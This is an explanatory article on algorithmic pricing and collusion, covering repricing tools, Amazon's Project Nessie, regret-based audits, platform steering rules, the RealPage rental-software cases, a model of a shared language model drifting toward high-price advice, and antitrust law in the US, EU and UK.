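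A program that undercuts a rival's price can also follow that price upward, even if its owner didn't intend it to. Suppose two merchants sell the same item, and each uses a program that charges slightly less than the other, down to a minimum of $12. Both prices soon reach $12. One merchant then sets its program to raise its price to $20 every night. The other program still undercuts its rival, so its price rises to just under $20. If prices then fall steadily back to $12 over the day, the average is $16.

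In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, prices eventually rose by 11.4% after a merchant adopted a resetting strategy. A product that went through both changes in turn would end up at about its original price. Repricing tools may therefore have lowered prices in these markets only temporarily, although the two estimates may not apply to the same products.

The resulting price patterns look like Edgeworth cycles, but Musolff finds that the data better fit a model in which merchants choose a strategy and leave a program to carry it out. The average price over a cycle equals the monopoly price, so customers who buy near the peak pay more than a monopolist would charge. Cycles were fairly rare in the data, even among products with at least one merchant using a repricing tool. Musolff warns that cycles and prices could increase significantly if the available tools stay the same.

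### Project Nessie

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleges that Amazon used a secret algorithm called Project Nessie to identify products for which other online stores were likely to match a price increase. The FTC says Amazon used the algorithm to extract more than a billion dollars, according to *US judge sets October 2026 trial for FTC antitrust suit against Amazon*, a February 2024 Reuters story published in Marianas Variety.

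The two-shop example shows why such predictions would be valuable. The slow shop earns $250 if it keeps its price at $15. If it raises the price to $16, it earns $259 if its rival follows and $240 if it does not, so the increase is worthwhile only if the rival is more than about 52% likely to follow. A program that predicts rivals' reactions well can raise prices only on the products where rivals are likely enough to follow.

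In December 2023, Amazon asked the court to dismiss the whole suit, arguing that the FTC had confused "common retail practices" with anticompetitive conduct and had failed to identify any harm to consumers. Fortune (2024) reported that Judge John Chun allowed the FTC's case to proceed but dismissed a few claims by the states that had joined it. In March 2025, the judge finally rejected claims about Nessie under New Jersey and Pennsylvania law. According to Law360's *Federal Trade Commission et al v. Amazon.com Inc*, he did not consider the project "unconscionable" or Amazon's concealment of it deceptive. This state-law ruling did not decide the FTC's own claims.

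The trial is due to begin on March 29, 2027, without a jury. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* reports that the two sides have argued over whether to keep that date, because Amazon also faces a trial in California whose timing is uncertain. Both sides filed their latest pretrial answers on November 25, 2026 (Rhodes, 2026, *Price Fixing*).

Those filings concern a different set of rules, which the FTC and the states say cost American consumers more than $11 billion a year. The FTC alleges that if Amazon finds a seller's product at a lower price on another site, it removes the seller's offer from the Buy Box, an important route to sales. Amazon says its pricing rules protect customers' trust. If the FTC is right, these rules resemble enforcement more than Nessie does, because sellers can lose sales on Amazon for offering a discount elsewhere. But the marketplace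 enforces the rules, and the sellers it disciplines may never have wanted high prices.

### What a seller could have earned

None of the two-shop outcomes involves a price war, so a test for punishment would miss them. Computer scientists have proposed judging sellers by their regret instead. Regret is how much more a seller would have earned by following a better fixed rule over the same history of rivals' choices. In the simplest version, the fixed rule is a single price. If r₁, r₂ and so on are the rival's prices, p₁, p₂ and so on are the seller's, and u is the seller's profit, then

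regret = max over p of Σ u(p, rₜ) − Σ u(pₜ, rₜ)

Swap regret is more demanding. It allows a separate replacement for every price the seller used, such as "charge $9 whenever you charged $10".

Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs them nothing. One customer arrives each week and buys from the cheaper seller, or picks one at random if the prices are equal. Prices are in whole dollars, and both sellers charge $10, then $6, then $4. The table shows one seller's average earnings.

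| Week | Price both charged | Seller's earnings | Earnings if it had always charged $5 | Earnings if it had charged $1 less each week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | $5 | $5 | $9 |
| 2 | $6 | $3 | $5 | $5 |
| 3 | $4 | $2 | $0 | $3 |
| Total | | $10 | $10 | $17 |

No single price would have earned more than $10, so the seller's regret is zero. Its swap regret is $7, because it could have undercut its rival every week. If the sellers repeated this pattern forever, neither would have any regret, even though the average price would be $6.67 and the competitive price is at most $2.

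A no-regret rule guarantees that average regret per period shrinks towards zero whatever the rival does, and a no-swap-regret rule guarantees the same for swap regret. If both sellers have vanishing swap regret, prices converge to the competitive level. Prices also converge to that level if the goods are identical and both sellers use a common kind of no-regret rule that favours whichever price would have done best against the rival's past prices.

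### High prices without threats

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens if only one seller uses such a rule. The other seller draws its price at random from the same distribution in every period, regardless of what its rival does, so it cannot threaten its rival.

In the main model, the sellers offer identical goods that cost nothing to produce. The customer always buys from the cheaper seller and will pay up to 1. The monopoly price is therefore 1, and the competitive price is close to 0. If the fixed seller always charged 0.90, the learner would charge slightly less and make every sale. Random prices prevent this because the learner cannot predict the price it has to undercut.

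Suppose first that the fixed seller's prices are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A learner that charges p is cheaper with probability 1 − p, so it earns p(1 − p) on average, which is highest at p = 0.50. The distribution never changes, so a no-regret learner must charge about 0.50 in nearly every period, earning about 0.25 each time. The fixed seller is cheaper half the time, at an average price of 0.25, and earns 0.125 per period on average. Customers therefore pay 0.375 on average, far above the competitive price, even though the fixed seller ignores the learner's prices.

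The fixed seller can do better with a different distribution. When there are very many possible prices, its best distribution gives the learner nearly the same profit at every price from about 0.37 upwards.

| Learner's price | Chance that the fixed seller charges more | Learner's average profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 92% | 0.37 |
| 0.50 | 74% | 0.37 |
| 0.75 | 49% | 0.37 |
| 0.98 | 38% | 0.37 |

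The fixed seller can make 0.98 the learner's best price by charging 0.99 slightly more often. The learner then charges 0.98 and sells to a little over a third of customers, while the fixed seller serves the rest at lower prices. Each seller earns about 0.37. Customers pay about 0.74 on average, nearly three-quarters of the monopoly price. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found averages close to this in calculations with up to 200 possible prices.

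If the second seller makes a profit, the learner does too, whatever strategy the second seller uses. To earn c per period on average, the second seller must charge at least c/2 in at least a fraction c/2 of periods. The learner could then have earned at least c²/8 per period by always charging c/2, so a no-regret learner must earn at least about that much.

If the learner also has no swap regret, the two strategies form an approximate equilibrium. The second seller could gain almost nothing from any other program, including one that makes threats, and the learner is already giving its best reply to the fixed distribution. This equilibrium contradicts the view of Harrington and of Calvano and colleagues that high prices come either from a scheme of reward and punishment or from a failure to optimise. The outcome is cartel-like, though it is still not collusion by their definition.

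The near-monopoly prices come from numerical calculations, and the formal guarantee is much weaker. For random pricing, the proof guarantees the second seller about 0.01 per period, which is above the competitive price only if there are more than about 200 possible prices.

The model also makes strong assumptions. There are only two sellers, and high prices never drive customers out of the market. The learner can work out what every other price would have earned, and the second seller sticks to its distribution long enough for the learner to adapt to it. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues extend the result to a form of logit demand if customers are sensitive enough to price differences.

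The second seller must also earn at least as much as it would by pricing at random. Two sellers that both use ordinary no-regret rules earn less than that, because they compete away nearly all their profit. A firm that notices this has a strong reason to stop learning from its rival and commit to a distribution of prices. It is uncertain whether real firms would find a good distribution, since calculating one requires a fairly accurate model of demand.

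### Auditing a seller's regret

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes that a regulator test sellers' regret using the data their pricing programs collect. The test measures swap regret, which the paper calls calibrated regret. The sellers in the three-week example would pass a test of ordinary regret but fail this one, because each earned $10 and could have earned another $7. A program that adapts its prices well to market conditions can pass if it collects enough data about the prices it did not choose. The test allows a seller to use private information about supply and demand, so a shop that raises its price before a busy weekend can still pass.

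Data on past sales may be consistent with several estimates of what another price would have earned. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) therefore uses the highest regret, or missed profit, consistent with the data. A seller passes only if its data rule out a large missed profit, so it has a reason to experiment with prices and keep good records. The paper also shows that a rival can manipulate a seller with low ordinary regret into charging supracompetitive prices, which is one reason for the stricter test.

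If every seller in the market passes, prices should in theory be close to competitive. The regulator would get this useful evidence without having to force price cuts or read anyone's code. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) suggests that a regulator might require sellers to use competitive programs like these.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show why it is not enough for one seller to pass the test. Their learner has no swap regret, so it legitimately passes while charging 0.98. An authority that tested only firms with learning software could approve this seller and overlook its rival, which keeps prices high by drawing its own from a fixed distribution.

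If the authority tested that rival too, the rival would fail by a wide margin. With the learner at 0.98, the rival could have charged 0.97 and sold to every customer, yet it earned only 0.37. In effect, the cheaper seller would fail for charging too little. The test treats the learner's prices as fixed, although the learner would soon have undercut a steady price of 0.97. The result would correctly show that the market is not competitive, but it would be a poor guide to what the seller should change.

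The audit would also have trouble detecting smaller departures from competition. In the two-shop example with hourly updates, the fast shop has no regret. The slow shop could have earned about $10 more per week by charging $15.19 while its rival stayed at $15.47. That gain is less than 4% of its profit, so a regulator would need accurate data to detect it.

Sellers can also pass an audit by pretending to have higher costs, as Hartline and colleagues acknowledge. If both shops in the example set prices simultaneously and the true cost is $10, the competitive price is $15. If both convince the regulator that a pack costs them $16, a price of $20 looks competitive. An audit would therefore need reliable cost records as well as prices and sales.

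### Steering buyers towards lower prices

An online marketplace can make price cuts more rewarding by changing what buyers see. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) studies rules that give sellers more exposure when they lower their prices. In theory, such rules can strongly benefit consumers even if the sellers are infinitely patient and want to collude. In simulations with pricing algorithms, however, consumers sometimes gained only when the rules took past behaviour into account and treated sellers unequally.

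A simple rule would show buyers only the cheapest seller. With this rule and two sellers, the discount factor needed for a trigger strategy rises from 0.39 in the logit market to about 0.50. Patient sellers still meet that threshold easily, because they can take turns being the cheapest and share the profit over time.

A rule with memory can make undercutting profitable for longer. Suppose a seller who undercuts its rival becomes the only one buyers see for the next 14 periods, whatever the rival does. The threshold becomes (1/2) to the power 1/14, or about 0.952. Sellers with a discount factor of 0.95, the value in most of the pricing experiments, could no longer sustain the monopoly price. The rule deliberately treats sellers unequally, since two with the same price could get very different exposure. Johnson and colleagues found that their more sophisticated rules led to low prices by stopping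 the algorithms from taking turns making sales and splitting the profit.

These rules may do less against high prices that involve no threats. If buyers see only the cheapest offer, the market closely resembles the one where a seller that randomizes its prices can keep a learner near the monopoly price. A simple steering rule could therefore discourage a slow shop from leading prices upwards without stopping the random-pricing strategy.

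The marketplace's operator must also want lower prices. Courthoud's *Algorithmic Collusion on Online Marketplaces* simulated a platform that used its own learning program to decide which products to feature. The platform prevented collusion when its fees tied its income more closely to sales volume, and helped it when they tied its income more closely to sellers' profits. An operator that takes a share of sellers' profits has little reason to adopt a rule that would reduce them.

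## Rental software and other shared advisers

In the markets described so far, each agent set prices for one seller and pursued that seller's profit. Competing sellers can also take their prices from a shared adviser. The best-known example is RealPage, a Texas software company that recommends rents to landlords who compete for the same tenants. Unlike independent programs that find high prices on their own, an adviser with many competing customers doesn't need to learn a cartel strategy by trial and error, because it can recommend to each customer the price that suits the whole group. RealPage denies wrongdoing, and the main cases against it ended in settlements without a ruling on whether it broke the law.

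### How the software recommended rents

RealPage, whose main pricing product was YieldStar, bought a competing product, Lease Rent Options (LRO), in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) estimates from RealPage's figures that its software covered about 4.2 million apartments in 2023, a tenth of all US rentals and over 30% of those in buildings with at least 20 apartments.

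YieldStar collected data on occupancy, lease renewals, discounts and the rents that other participating landlords charged, according to the Roosevelt Institute's *Algorithmic Price Fixing and Housing Justice*. The software then recommended a rent for each apartment. Fortune (2025) reports that landlords received new recommendations daily. Managers could click "Accept Rates" or "Review Rates", and reportedly accepted the recommended rent 80–90% of the time.

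RealPage says the software does more than copy the neighbours' rents. It uses pooled, anonymised rents to help estimate how strongly demand reacts to a change in rent. That reaction depends on whose rent changes. Suppose a building has 200 occupied apartments, each with a rent of $1,500 a month and a monthly profit of $500, and the software is calculating whether to raise the rent by $15.

| | Tenants who leave | Monthly profit |
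|---|---|---|
| No increase | 0 | $100,000 |
| Only this building raises its rent | 7 | $99,395 |
| Competing buildings raise theirs too | 4 | $100,940 |

The software will advise against the increase if it estimates demand for this building alone, but it will recommend the increase to all its customers if it estimates demand for all their buildings together. Calder-Wang and Kim say it is unclear which calculation RealPage used. The software could even make the second calculation by mistake. If it raised rents at many buildings at once, it could underestimate how many tenants one building would lose by raising its rent alone, as sellers do when their price experiments coincide.

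### Coordination or better forecasts?

Unlike the economists who studied German petrol stations, Calder-Wang and Kim knew which software each landlord used. They collected this information by hand from archived industry surveys, press releases and social media, and combined it with yearly rents and occupancy rates from 2005 to 2019 for about 37,000 buildings in 50 metropolitan areas. By 2019, 34% of the apartments in these buildings had algorithmic pricing.

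Software can raise rents without any coordination if it helps landlords notice rising demand sooner. In a recession, it should also help them cut rents sooner, whereas coordination should keep rents up. From 2008 to 2010, landlords with the software charged less than similar landlords without it and had fewer empty apartments. From 2014 to 2016, they charged more and had more empty apartments. The recession result is strong evidence that the software made rents more responsive to demand, but the later result could be explained by either responsiveness or coordination.

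A comparison of neighbourhoods gives some evidence of coordination. Users of the software charged more and had more empty apartments where more of their neighbours had the same product, while the number of neighbours with the competing product made no significant difference. If the software only improved forecasts, rents and occupancy should rise or fall together as more buildings in a neighbourhood adopt it. However, higher costs in the neighbourhoods with more users could produce the same pattern.

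To account for landlords' costs, Calder-Wang and Kim estimated how renters in ten cities choose between buildings. From this they calculated the markup each landlord would charge if it maximised its own profit, and the markup if users of the same software maximised their joint profit. Subtracting each markup from the actual rent gives what the landlord's cost must be if that theory of pricing is right. For a rent of $1,500, markups of $460 and $485 would imply costs of $1,040 and $1,015. A landlord's costs should not depend on factors such as the number of similar buildings nearby, so the better theory is the one whose implied costs are less related to those factors.

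For 2009 to 2017, the test favoured joint profit for both products, with test statistics of 2.93 for RealPage's users and 2.67 for LRO's (values above 1.96 are statistically significant). There was no significant evidence that users of one product coordinated with users of the other. After RealPage bought LRO, the test could not distinguish full coordination among all their users from competition, perhaps because RealPage kept the two products separate.

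Coordination raised rents by an estimated $25 per apartment per month in 2019. For 4.2 million apartments, that comes to about $1.25 billion a year (the paper gives $1.5 billion, which doesn't match its monthly figure). The estimate is the difference between the two calculated markups, not a directly observed increase. It could be too low, because landlords without the software probably raised their rents in response.

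The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) also tried to isolate the effect of coordination. Its estimate was much higher, at $70 a month, or more than $3.8 billion in 2023, according to NLIHC's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*. Calder-Wang and Kim get $53 if they assume that RealPage eventually coordinated the users of both products, so the estimates depend heavily on assumptions about who coordinates with whom.

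The test compares two theories, and both could be wrong. It also cannot show whether anything stopped a landlord from rejecting a recommendation and undercutting the others, so the high rents may have been only a cartel-like outcome. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, a preliminary draft by Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), points out that pooled information can change rents even when nobody colludes. It proposes a way to identify rents so high that only a threat of punishment could sustain them.

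### The defence of shared software

RealPage stresses that landlords may change or ignore its recommendations, and that conditions inside a building matter much more than a competitor's rents. Its chief executive, Dirk Wakeham, said the company helps landlords make "informed, independent decisions", according to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*. Harrington has argued that a supplier should want to recommend competitive prices, because excessive ones could drive customers away. This argument is more convincing for a supplier with few customers. A supplier that already advises a large share of a city's landlords can raise profits for all of them at once, which gives them a reason to stay.

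Doane, Froeb and colleagues, in *Apartment Competition and the RealPage Case*, argue that coordination has little to offer landlords. They put Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate at roughly 1.5% of rent, far below the double-digit overcharges typical of cartels. US apartments were 94.3% occupied in February 2026, so a landlord that raises its rent loses few tenants to neighbours that are almost full. The landlord can therefore charge nearly as much alone as it could in a cartel. (Two of the four have consulted on algorithmic price-fixing cases.)

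They also argue that shared data can lower rents. A landlord that knows its neighbours have many empty apartments will cut its rent to compete with them. Better forecasts also give it less reason to keep an apartment empty in the hope of a higher offer.

The point about capacity may well explain why the estimated increase in rents is small, but across so many apartments it still adds up to over a billion dollars a year. The prediction about forecasts fits the recession, when landlords with the software had lower rents and fewer empty apartments, but not the recovery, when they had higher rents and more empty apartments.

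### A language model that leans towards high prices

Competitors who ask the same language model for prices may receive similar advice even if they share no data. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (Jo, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) shows in a theoretical model that consumers are worse off when firms' algorithms make more correlated predictions.

*LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) studies how such advice could push prices up over time. Two sellers ask the same model whether to charge a high or a low price, and both follow its answer. The payoffs are the same as in Banchio and Mantegazza's investment game. Each seller earns 2r if both prices are high and 2 if both are low. If the prices differ, the cheaper seller earns 2 + r and the other earns r.

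The language model's propensity θ is the probability that it leans towards the high price in a given round. This leaning is the same for both sellers. The model's fidelity ρ, between 0.5 and 1, is the probability that a recommendation follows the leaning. The model may depart from its leaning for one seller and not the other. The table shows the sellers' average profits when r = 1.5 and θ = 0.5.

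| Fidelity ρ | Chance that both get the same advice | Profit after high-price advice | Profit after low-price advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 58% | 2.37 | 2.63 |
| 0.9 | 82% | 2.73 | 2.27 |

The provider periodically retrains the model on both sellers' results. If average profits were higher after high-price advice, θ rises. With a fidelity of 0.9, the high price looks better, although either seller would have earned more by charging the low price. The retraining attributes profit to a seller's own high price when it came from its rival's high price.

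When θ = 0.5, the high price looks better if the chance that both sellers get the same advice is greater than 1/r. This gives a threshold for fidelity:

ρc = (1 + √((2 − r)/r)) / 2

For r = 1.5, the threshold fidelity is about 0.79. Below it, retraining always leads the model to favour low prices. Above it, the result depends on where θ starts. With a fidelity of 0.85, a model that starts with θ above 0.15 ends up with θ at about 0.85 and recommends the high price about 74% of the time. With perfect fidelity, θ rises to 1 from any starting point between 0 and 1.

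These results assume that the provider uses a very large number of rounds each time it retrains the model. With few rounds, chance can push the model towards low prices. Cao and Hu simulated each retraining schedule 20 times, with a fidelity of 0.85 and a starting θ of 0.5. The model settled on high prices in 15% of runs when the provider retrained after every round, and in all runs when it retrained after every 64. Cao and Hu warn that two ordinary practices could therefore encourage high prices, since firms reduce the randomness in a model's answers to make them reproducible and providers retrain rarely because it is expensive.

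The result depends mainly on the sellers sharing the model's leaning. If the leaning were independent for each seller, the high price would always look worse. Cao and Hu leave out that real shops would also tell the model about their own costs, stock and past sales, and so might get quite different advice. They also assume that the provider can observe both sellers' prices and profits, or at least good substitutes for them. A shared model can give correlated advice without pooled data, but in this theory prices drift upwards only if the provider learns from both sellers.

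Nothing enforces the high prices, which last only because both sellers trust the adviser. In the example with a fidelity of 0.85, each seller ends up earning about 2.74 per round, but a seller that ignored the advice and always charged the low price would earn about 3.11.

The June revision of Cao and Hu (2026), *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture*, no longer has "collusion" in its title. It adds that using different AI providers, making the advice noisier or following it less often all push the market towards competition. The evidence on using different models is less clear, since mixing them did not reliably lower prices in Lee's experiment.

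### When the law sees an agreement

In the US, collusion violates the Sherman Act only if competitors have agreed to it. The equivalent EU and UK rules also cover a "concerted practice", in which firms knowingly coordinate without reaching an agreement. Under either approach, a firm may normally watch its rivals' prices and respond to them. Iacobucci (2024) explains that antitrust law mostly leaves tacit collusion to merger control, which tries to stop markets from becoming concentrated enough for it to work. Two firms whose separate programs learned to keep prices high would therefore probably escape liability. Schwartz (2026), in *Anticompetitive Interdependence in “Gullible” Pricing Algorithms*, finds it hard to imagine how any existing antitrust law would prohibit this.

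When competitors share a supplier, investigators have more evidence to examine, including contracts and shared data. Competitors who agree with each other to use a particular pricing algorithm are already breaking the law, as Iacobucci notes, and the remedy is not to agree. The case is harder when each firm signs up separately and never discusses the software with its rivals.

In *Gibson*, a case about hotel-pricing software, a US federal appeals court ruled against the customers who sued. The hotels did not have to follow the software's recommendations, but they usually did, and could have them applied automatically. In *Algorithmic Price Fixing*, Hovenkamp thinks the court got this wrong and the Justice Department's approach is correct. McQuade (2025) argues that current law does not deal adequately with RealPage and that new legislation is needed.

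Coordination through a shared language model would be even harder to prosecute, because two shops that happen to choose the same popular chatbot have not agreed on anything, and the provider may not know that they compete.

### How the RealPage cases ended

The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024. The two sides settled in November 2025, and a judge had approved the settlement by May 19, 2026, according to Dixon's *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (2026). The department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) states that the parties settled without a trial or a decision on any issue of fact or law. RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing.

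ProPublica reports that the settlement bars RealPage from using competitively sensitive data shared among landlords to recommend rents, and from running market surveys to collect such data. Doane and colleagues add that any data it uses must be at least twelve months old, and that it may not model markets smaller than a state. The age limit should make it much harder to coordinate current rents. But the limit on local modelling could lead the software to recommend rents that are too high, because statewide estimates may understate how easily tenants move between neighbouring buildings.

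Several landlords have settled too. Greystar, which manages over 820,000 rental units, reached a deal with the Justice Department and agreed to pay nine states $7 million, according to Courthouse News. Willow Bridge, another large manager, settled with the department in July 2026, according to Law360's *Willow Bridge Reaches DOJ Deal To End Price-Fixing Claims*. North Carolina's own case was still active when the judge approved the federal settlement with RealPage, according to WSOC-TV.

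Renters will receive more than the governments. A federal court has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). They cover people who rented in buildings licensed to use the software between October 2018 and November 2025 (Angeion Group, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*). The settlements come to about $86 for each of the 4.2 million apartments. For those seven years, that equals three and a half months of the rent increase that Calder-Wang and Kim estimated.

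### California, New York and the UK

California has amended its antitrust law to prohibit anyone from distributing a common pricing algorithm while coercing others to adopt its recommended prices. The amendment took effect in January 2026 and is not limited to housing. Hovenkamp believes it would have changed the result in *Gibson* if the case had been brought under state law. This is uncertain because the hotels were free to reject the recommendations, and a court would have to decide how much pressure amounts to coercion.

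New York has banned algorithmic pricing in rental markets. Doane and colleagues (2026) report that RealPage is challenging the ban on constitutional grounds. They object that the ban treats all such pricing as suspect, including uses that might lower rents.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority explained in March 2026 that firms can break existing law by exchanging sensitive information through a software supplier, even if they never contact each other. A firm may also be liable if it could reasonably expect its price recommendations to draw on a competitor's confidential data, even if no one told it that they did. This could matter for language models if a provider trains on conversations in which competing shops reveal their costs and profits. Suppliers can also be liable, and fines can reach 10% of a firm's annual turnover.

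The authority accepts that when programs respond predictably to each other, the cartel ban applies only if their conduct amounts to an agreement or concerted practice. But it can open a market investigation, which lets it address coordination without proving that the firms reached any understanding. Of the powers described here, this seems best suited to programs that independently learn to keep prices high.

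### Liability without an agreement

Harrington has proposed banning pricing programs that keep prices high by rewarding and punishing rivals. Courts look for an agreement partly because they cannot see what managers are thinking, but experts can inspect a program's code or test how it responds to a price cut. Such tests can miss enforcement, and a high price may not depend on enforcement. An audit of sellers' regret would avoid the second problem. For shared software, Calder-Wang and Kim suggest that results like theirs could justify an investigation or help a court infer an agreement.

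Schwartz is more concerned about simple programs. With a typical repricing tool, an online shop chooses which competitor to follow, how far above or below that competitor to charge, and its minimum and maximum prices. Schwartz calls such programs "gullible" because they copy a rival's price without using any other information. Like the price-matching program in the two-shop example, they never detect that undercutting would be profitable, so they never undermine a high price.

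The Federal Trade Commission's claim about Project Nessie tests the limits of existing law by relying on a ban on unfair methods of competition, which can cover conduct that other antitrust laws do not. The claim is against Amazon, which allegedly exploited its rivals' programs, not against the rivals. Schwartz proposes that firms using pricing algorithms should have a duty of care to make sure the algorithms are not unreasonably gullible. A shop could then be liable for carelessness with its software even if it never intended to raise prices.

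The main objection to wider liability is that it could deter useful pricing. Many shops pass on discounts by matching a competitor's price, and a small shop that cannot judge whether its software is "unreasonably" gullible might stop using it. Schwartz proposes a duty of care partly because of the same concern about antitrust law. The rental study shows that a broad ban could also prevent price cuts. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that in Seattle in 2009, when few landlords had the software, its faster response to the recession lowered their rents by more than coordination raised them. By 2019, both the software's responsiveness and coordination were pushing rents up.

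McQuade recommends laws that restrict only the critical features of schemes like RealPage's. One such law could require each recommendation from rental software to maximise the profit of the landlord receiving it, without counting other customers' gains. Landlords could still cut rents quickly in a recession. To check compliance, a regulator would need access to the software, which Calder-Wang and Kim did not have for their study.
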